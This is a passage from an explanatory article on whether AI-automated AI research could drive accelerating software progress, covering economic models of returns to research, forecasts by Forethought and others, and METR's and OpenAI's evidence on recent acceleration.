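If compute follows its old path, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The result depends on how well labour can replace compute:

| Assumption | Labour needed for efficiency gains twice as fast | Three times as fast |
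|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, with a weight of 0.45 on compute | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, with equal weights (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| p = −0.2, with equal weights | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| p = −0.4, with equal weights | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| p = −1, with equal weights | unlimited | impossible |

Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help from AI to keep the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the speed-up in labour would have to be about 10 times, with a wide margin of error.

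A tenfold speed-up usually produces more valuable work than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the speed-up to a world in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Under the formula, if experiment compute stayed fixed, this speed-up would make efficiency improve only 3.2 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close, but it only weakly supports the formula, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and the step to a factor of ten is a judgement rather than a calculation.

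The estimate also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI speeds up researchers, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has a strong incentive to buy more. If Anthropic had twice the experiment compute that its earlier growth would have given it, then under Cotra's formula, tripling the speed of efficiency gains would take only 4.5 times the labour instead of nine times. Tadepalli calculates that AI was responsible for less than half of the acceleration once the additional compute is counted, while METR had put its share at 80%. A smaller contribution from labour means that less of the acceleration would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.

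## Returns to research: would the loop sustain itself on fixed hardware?

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up only if the supply of research grows faster than the work the next improvement requires.

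Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18 after that, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and even an endless series would take only eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

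### A model of the loop

The standard model of this process comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Chad Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × L^m

A is the level of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. (These letters are unrelated to those in the loss formula.) The constant m measures how much extra labour helps. If m is 0.5, four times as much labour doubles the speed. The constant b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Doubling A means the same chips can do twice as much research, either by running twice as many AI researchers or by running researchers that are better by an equivalent amount.

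Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour on fixed chips is proportional to A. With suitable units L equals A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 + m − b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(m − b)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(m − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − m) times as long. Progress accelerates if m is larger than b, which is the same as

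r = m / b > 1

The ratio r is the returns to research. Suppose that b is 1 and the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 26 months | 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.1 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 | half | 6 hours | 8 months |

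At r = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, at which point the software in the model becomes infinitely good. Real software can't become infinitely good, so some limit outside the equation has to end the acceleration.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

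While r determines whether progress accelerates, m determines how quickly. In the table's example with r = 1.2, m is also 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. That is unlikely, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and share the chips for experiments. In an August 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden use an m of 0.3. With the same r, each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the 31 months become almost ten years.

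### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r from the years in which people did all the research. In Jones's model, software grows at a steady rate only if the gain from extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

m × growth rate of L = b × growth rate of A

So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, or equivalently the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, the median algorithm in a broad survey of computer science became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Over a similar period, the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of roughly 4.

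Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields. All except the last come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for true-or-false logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on computer vision, where the 90% range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates mostly leave out post-training and gains in ability, and including either could double r. They therefore guessed that r was between 1 and 4. For a takeoff on fixed hardware, they lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments.

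Davidson and Houlden later started from the computer vision estimate and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
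| Earlier research has used up more of the easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, which implies about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. Most of the adjustments are judgement calls. The second row, for instance, assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as having four times as many researchers, once a developer uses the gain to train a more capable model.

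Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, who have also estimated r, argue that both the data and the model are poor. Counting papers about language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting staff and chips at AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true r could be higher. The output data are often a single average growth rate for a whole period. Economists built the model for economies that grow a few percent a year, not for a research workforce that grows a thousandfold.

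Their largest correction is for fixed compute. They put compute at about two thirds of research spending and labour at one third. In the Cobb-Douglas form of the model, only labour's third of the research input can grow on fixed chips. This divides r by three and puts all their own central estimates below 1.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction for experiments, lowering r from 4 to 3. They reason that the most important experiments are as large as a frontier run, and that the number of those did not grow in the past either. If their fourth step divided r by three instead, the later steps would bring it down to about 0.5, and progress would slow from the start. With their other median values, whether r starts above or below 1 therefore depends on the size of this correction.

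### A forecast for the first year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all research at an AI company with a fixed stock of chips. They assumed that 30 AI systems would replace each human researcher, each as capable as the researcher but 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times the research labour.

Surveys of AI researchers suggested that this would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast. A simple formula gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

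They also had to guess how far software could improve before it reached its limits. A person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, and they assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸. With a margin for error, matching human learning would therefore save a factor of 100 to a million. They expected to be able to go a further 10,000- to 10-billion-fold beyond that, for several reasons:

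- By the Chinchilla ratio, the brain gets far too little data for its size.
- People spend most of their time learning things that have nothing to do with their work.
- AI could prepare much better teaching material.
- A computer can use learning methods that would be physically impossible in a brain.

In total, software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. By comparison, the largest past saving that Davidson and Houlden found for a language model was about 100-fold in three years, for GPT-2. They call the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

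In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. With the median values, it drops from 1.2 to 1 after training efficiency has improved about 70-fold, and progress slows from then on. These are the results:

| Progress from software alone, in years at the recent overall pace | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
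| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. They assume that software has accounted for half of recent progress and more compute for the other half, so achieving three years' worth of overall progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

The one-year figures depend little on whether the loop accelerates. If software progress jumped to a new pace and stayed there, fitting six years of it into one would take a sixfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least that. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one would take a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. Both probabilities are very close to the full simulation's results.

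Acceleration matters much more for faster bursts. Without it, three years of progress in four months would take a constant 18-fold speed-up. The chance of that is 21%, about half the simulated figure. Ten years in four months would take a constant 60-fold speed-up, which is outside the assumed range, so the simulated 12% chance comes entirely from acceleration.

The one-year forecast therefore depends mainly on how much a sudden abundance of researchers would help. The simulation sets no limit on how far labour can replace compute. With the substitution formula and equal weights, 900 times the labour would speed up software progress about 10 times if p is −0.2, but only about 5 times if p is −0.4. If p is −0.4, making three years of progress in one year would also require some acceleration in progress.

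Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks, legal review or time to understand the results. They don't have much confidence in the specific numbers. In another version, AI takes over research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. That version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

### The months each new model takes to train

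In the basic model, every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, many improvements require a new training run, which can take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute.

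In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. Without retraining, he estimates that software efficiency would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, training runs would also have to take half as long, which uses up one more doubling. The pace would then double after about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer.

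A second calculation gives a much longer delay. Davidson assumed that AI took over research suddenly, with software already improving about ten times as fast as today and training runs still as long as before. The table shows how many months the model then takes to reach infinity:

| Doublings of software that double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
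| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If training runs take 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. The delay is smaller in the first calculation because developers there have already shortened their runs as progress sped up. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a model, would also reduce the delay.

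How soon training time becomes a limit depends on the length of the first run. In the example with b = 1, r = 1.2 and a first doubling of four months, each doubling takes less than three months once software has doubled three times. A developer with three-month runs would therefore reach the limit almost immediately. A developer with the 13-day run on 20,000 chips would reach it only after 17 doublings, a 130,000-fold improvement.

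Toby Ord emphasises this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also published by Forethought. He shows that progress can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential, but progress remains finite at every date. A minimum training time of even a few days would therefore rule out the most extreme scenarios but still allow very fast progress.

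### How strong the loop is today

Forethought's forecasts begin when AI can do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead ask whether AI's present contribution is already large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as efficiency growing faster and faster without any increase in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires

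return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better efficiency > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because training efficiency and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The condition then holds if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

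The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. Human labour is also only one input to research. If it counts for half, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4% per point.

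The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency improves. The table keeps the growth of research inputs at threefold a year and varies only the efficiency gain:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If recent progress has been tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to sustain the loop. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on a fairly cautious estimate of recent progress, although the 9% figure is on the generous side.

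Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

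This result is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's forecast. An AI that helps with some tasks makes research as a whole only a little faster, because people still have to do the rest. If AI could do every task, improving it would increase all of the research labour at once. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself in 2026 could therefore do so later, even if ideas were no easier to find.

### Does exponential effort rule out acceleration?

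Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the other values stay the same, that means each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort, and the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold increase, so much of the difference depends on how far to trust people's reports of their own productivity.

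Naam also argues that maintaining a steady pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. There is good historical evidence for this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen in many industries while each researcher achieved less.

The loop could still sustain itself as research gets harder, because a self-improving AI would also supply exponentially more research. In Eth and Davidson's second example, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, yet progress speeds up because there are twice as many researchers to write them. To show that the loop would die out, a sceptic has to show that the work required grows faster than the number of researchers who can do it, not just that ideas get harder to find. Naam addresses this by estimating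 the loop's strength.

Naam sees no sign of a runaway acceleration so far, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is undecided because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also doubts the answer matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas even without a runaway acceleration.

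### Friction that grows with scale

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects blog, accepts that AI will improve itself but expects growing losses along the way, a process he calls "lossy self-improvement". He describes three sources of friction. AI is good at improving a single measure, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers combine many changes without making the model worse at something else. As more AI agents are added, they increasingly repeat each other's work. People in a company will still decide who gets expensive chips and which projects to back.

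Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to illustrate the second problem. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most 1/s times as fast. A researcher who spends a tenth of their time choosing tasks and judging results could therefore become at most ten times as productive, even with unlimited agents. Few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day.

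Davidson and Houlden would reply that their forecast begins after AI has also taken over the choosing and judging. Their model also includes some duplication. With m = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. But the model keeps m constant, while Lambert expects the losses to grow. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, b is 0.25, so a small fall in m, from 0.3 to below 0.25, would stop the acceleration.

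Cunningham and colleagues show how an AI with narrow skills could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part becomes a thousand times as efficient, total compute falls by only about half. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of their peak speed, it can at most double in speed.

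An experiment by METR supports the idea that AI agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. The evidence comes from a single run on a narrow task that people had already optimised heavily, and later models may do better.

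Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. How slow that would be depends on the measure, because a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Even linear progress on that index could take AI far beyond human researchers.

Other limits would remain even with perfect coordination. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones's model leaves out these limits, so in it enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

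### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose new experiments. One would measure how much past software progress came from better data, as Patel and Han have since done in small training runs. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. A third would test how often methods that work in small runs also work in large ones.

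AI companies could do much of this work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of both labour and compute, and replacing some people with AI agents to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Companies could also publish the share of their total research budget that they spend on running AI researchers. This would help show how much research effort grows when AI improves, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. Full-scale tests would be much harder to arrange, because each would cost about as much as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

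## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's records show

AI companies rarely publish how well their models predict text before post-training, but OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did on 4 December. METR examined research at Anthropic during part of the summer and autumn and published its findings on 5 November. All three sources point to faster progress since late 2025 or early 2026. They are less clear about how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The difference matters because only the methods could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

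### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on one sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values are much lower than the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla because code is more predictable than ordinary web text.

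| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Techkoll reports that METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. At the faster rate, loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about three years at the old rate.

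Scaling laws suggest the fall in loss should have slowed. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. The fall can speed up only if effective compute grows much faster than before.

The 2020 scaling law, under which ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, gives a rough idea of how much faster. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.6-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 a year to about 40-fold. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to web text, so both figures could be well off for code.

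### A delayed jump

The early part of the record is as unusual as the later part. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving again with GPT-5.3. Over three years, efficiency gains of 3-fold a year would have cut the compute needed to reach a given loss 27-fold. OpenAI seems to have used such savings to make models cheaper rather than to lower loss, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

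The fall no longer looks fast when measured from GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026. The exact figure depends on the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have on OpenAI's code. Nobody knows the floor's value, but it must be below 0.68 if models can reach that loss. The first row below uses the 2020 law, which has no floor, and the other rows use the newer fit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

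| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Average per year since GPT-4 | Growth needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35-fold | 2.6-fold | 28-fold |
| 0.5 | 13-fold | 2.0-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.6 | 41-fold | 2.8-fold | 34-fold |
| 0.68 | 380-fold | 5.0-fold | 290-fold |

Every average is well below 15-fold a year, the rate at which effective compute grows if training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. If the true exponents for code were half as large, every figure in the table would be squared, and only the last row would exceed 15-fold a year. On these assumptions, OpenAI's loss fell unusually slowly for almost three years, then fell fast enough to make up part of the shortfall.

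gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, explains the jump in this way. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then used its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. About five or six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was enough time.

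Two years of research at 3-fold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 9, and a run three times as large would bring the total to 27-fold, almost exactly the growth in the first row of the table. Two years of ordinary progress in both compute and methods would give 225-fold growth, so the 290-fold growth in the last row would take only a little longer.

gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it. It requires no help from AI. If it is right, part of the fall came from better methods that a developer on fixed hardware could also have used, and part from additional chips. A loss curve can't separate the two without figures for the compute behind each model. The backlog would also run out, and loss would then fall more slowly.

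AI may still have contributed. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that, according to Pachocki, AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms at OpenAI. If Spud's run took three or four months, OpenAI must have settled its main design by about the end of 2025. The AI systems of 2026 would then have contributed little to the first drop in loss, though they could contribute more to later drops.

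METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, since a company that never stopped improving its pretraining would have no backlog to release. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain any speedup at Anthropic.

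The two companies measured loss on different test data, so the absolute values can't be compared. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a research article, so a loss of 0.8 on one company's sample can reflect a weaker model than a loss of 0.9 on the other's. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because the same improvement in a model produces a smaller fall in loss if the sample has a higher floor.

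Pachocki published the record partly to propose that developers stop at agreed levels of loss until their monitoring improves. But Lorica reports that Anthropic worries developers would turn to reinforcement learning instead, or use the time to find better training methods.

### Could the curve be a measurement error?

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample from one company's software may not represent code in general, let alone other text. If newer training sets contained more code written in a similar style, loss would fall faster on this sample than on anything else.

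Some evidence suggests that code is a reasonable choice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov got similar results for open-weight models whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. He did not test OpenAI's sample or its unreleased models.

Another possible error comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and replaced it with o200k for GPT-4o. o200k has about twice as many different tokens, so it can cover the same text with fewer of them. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss per token.

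If the new tokens are 5% longer on average and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 with the old tokenizer. Much of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would then have been progress, and METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration would be too high. But this error would not create the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

METR does not find the same break in capability scores in early 2026, on either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. If the loss curve is accurate, a much faster fall in loss did not immediately produce a much faster rise in scores. This would be consistent with METR's proposed explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

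However, something important did improve in 2026, because models with a loss below 0.8 have solved mathematical problems that earlier models could not, and their cybersecurity abilities have also changed greatly. The measurement problems cast more doubt on the factor of seven than on the finding that loss fell faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

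The team could see scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included the day each model became available to most employees. These dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and show when a model could start helping with research, which may be well before outsiders hear of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

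Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic's progress on clearly specified tasks was running at about double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
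| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, it is hard to tell from their scores how much better the newest one is.

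METR gives two possible reasons for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's own scale may have scored its earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first reason would mean that METR's main estimate overstates how much progress accelerated.

A slow period before late 2025 would have a similar effect. If Anthropic had been improving at three quarters of its usual pace and then sped up to 1.4 times its usual pace, the measured acceleration would be 1.9 times.

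### More compute or better methods?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most direct evidence in the records that methods can speed up capability gains without a matching increase in the size of training runs. METR's conclusion also fits Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP per run.

The trend on METR's graph since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before that. If Anthropic's scale works like Epoch AI's, 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Suppose physical training compute grew 5-fold a year throughout:

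| Acceleration | Points per year | Growth in effective compute | Efficiency gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 15 | 10-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
| 1.4 times | 21 | 27-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| 1.9 times | 29 | 87-fold a year | 17-fold a year |

Efficiency here includes post-training and every other improvement that raises scores without more training compute. An acceleration of 1.9 times implies that Anthropic achieved more than three times the efficiency gain implied by an acceleration of 1.4 times.

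The finding does not rule out a role for compute. METR's conclusion is about the growth of training compute, and Tadepalli objects that Anthropic may have bought more chips for experiments. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities research.

A larger model can also produce a jump even if training compute grows at its usual average rate, because developers increase model size unevenly. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR considered a jump without a steeper trend afterwards. The newest unreleased models made that less plausible than a lasting change of pace, but they do not rule out both together.

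### How much did AI contribute?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's estimates into a pace 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. If the overall pace were instead 1.4 times as fast, AI's share would make it only 1.3 times as fast.

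Anthropic's employees disagree about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. One researcher said that writing the code for an idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that AI help has led people to test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Both could be right, because new employees and AI agents each let a company test more ideas.

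Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. When code takes less effort to write, people write programs that would not have been worth the effort before, so the amount of code rises much faster than its value.

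METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the information METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on AI's share of the acceleration.

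Anthropic's own policy uses the factor of two in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

The company's August risk report had put the effect of AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate only slightly below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

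### What the speed-up says about bottlenecks

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Davidson, who has long argued that compute would not block a takeoff early on, treats this as modest support. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links:

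1. A higher capability score makes AI more useful as research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, as far as compute for experiments allows.
3. More research effort raises the capability score.

He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in scores led to a large rise in useful labour. The third link also looks somewhat stronger, since reinforcement learning made some progress easier than expected. His view of the second link, which depends on compute, has changed only slightly. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, but compute could still become a limit later.

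In the substitution formula, if p is −1 and labour and compute have equal weights, unlimited labour can at most double the pace of efficiency gains. If efficiency normally provides two thirds of progress, overall progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is just above that ceiling, while 1.3 is well below it. Any extra compute for experiments would raise the ceiling. The data therefore count against the strictest view only if AI's contribution was about as large as METR guesses. They hardly test milder cases, such as a p of −0.4.

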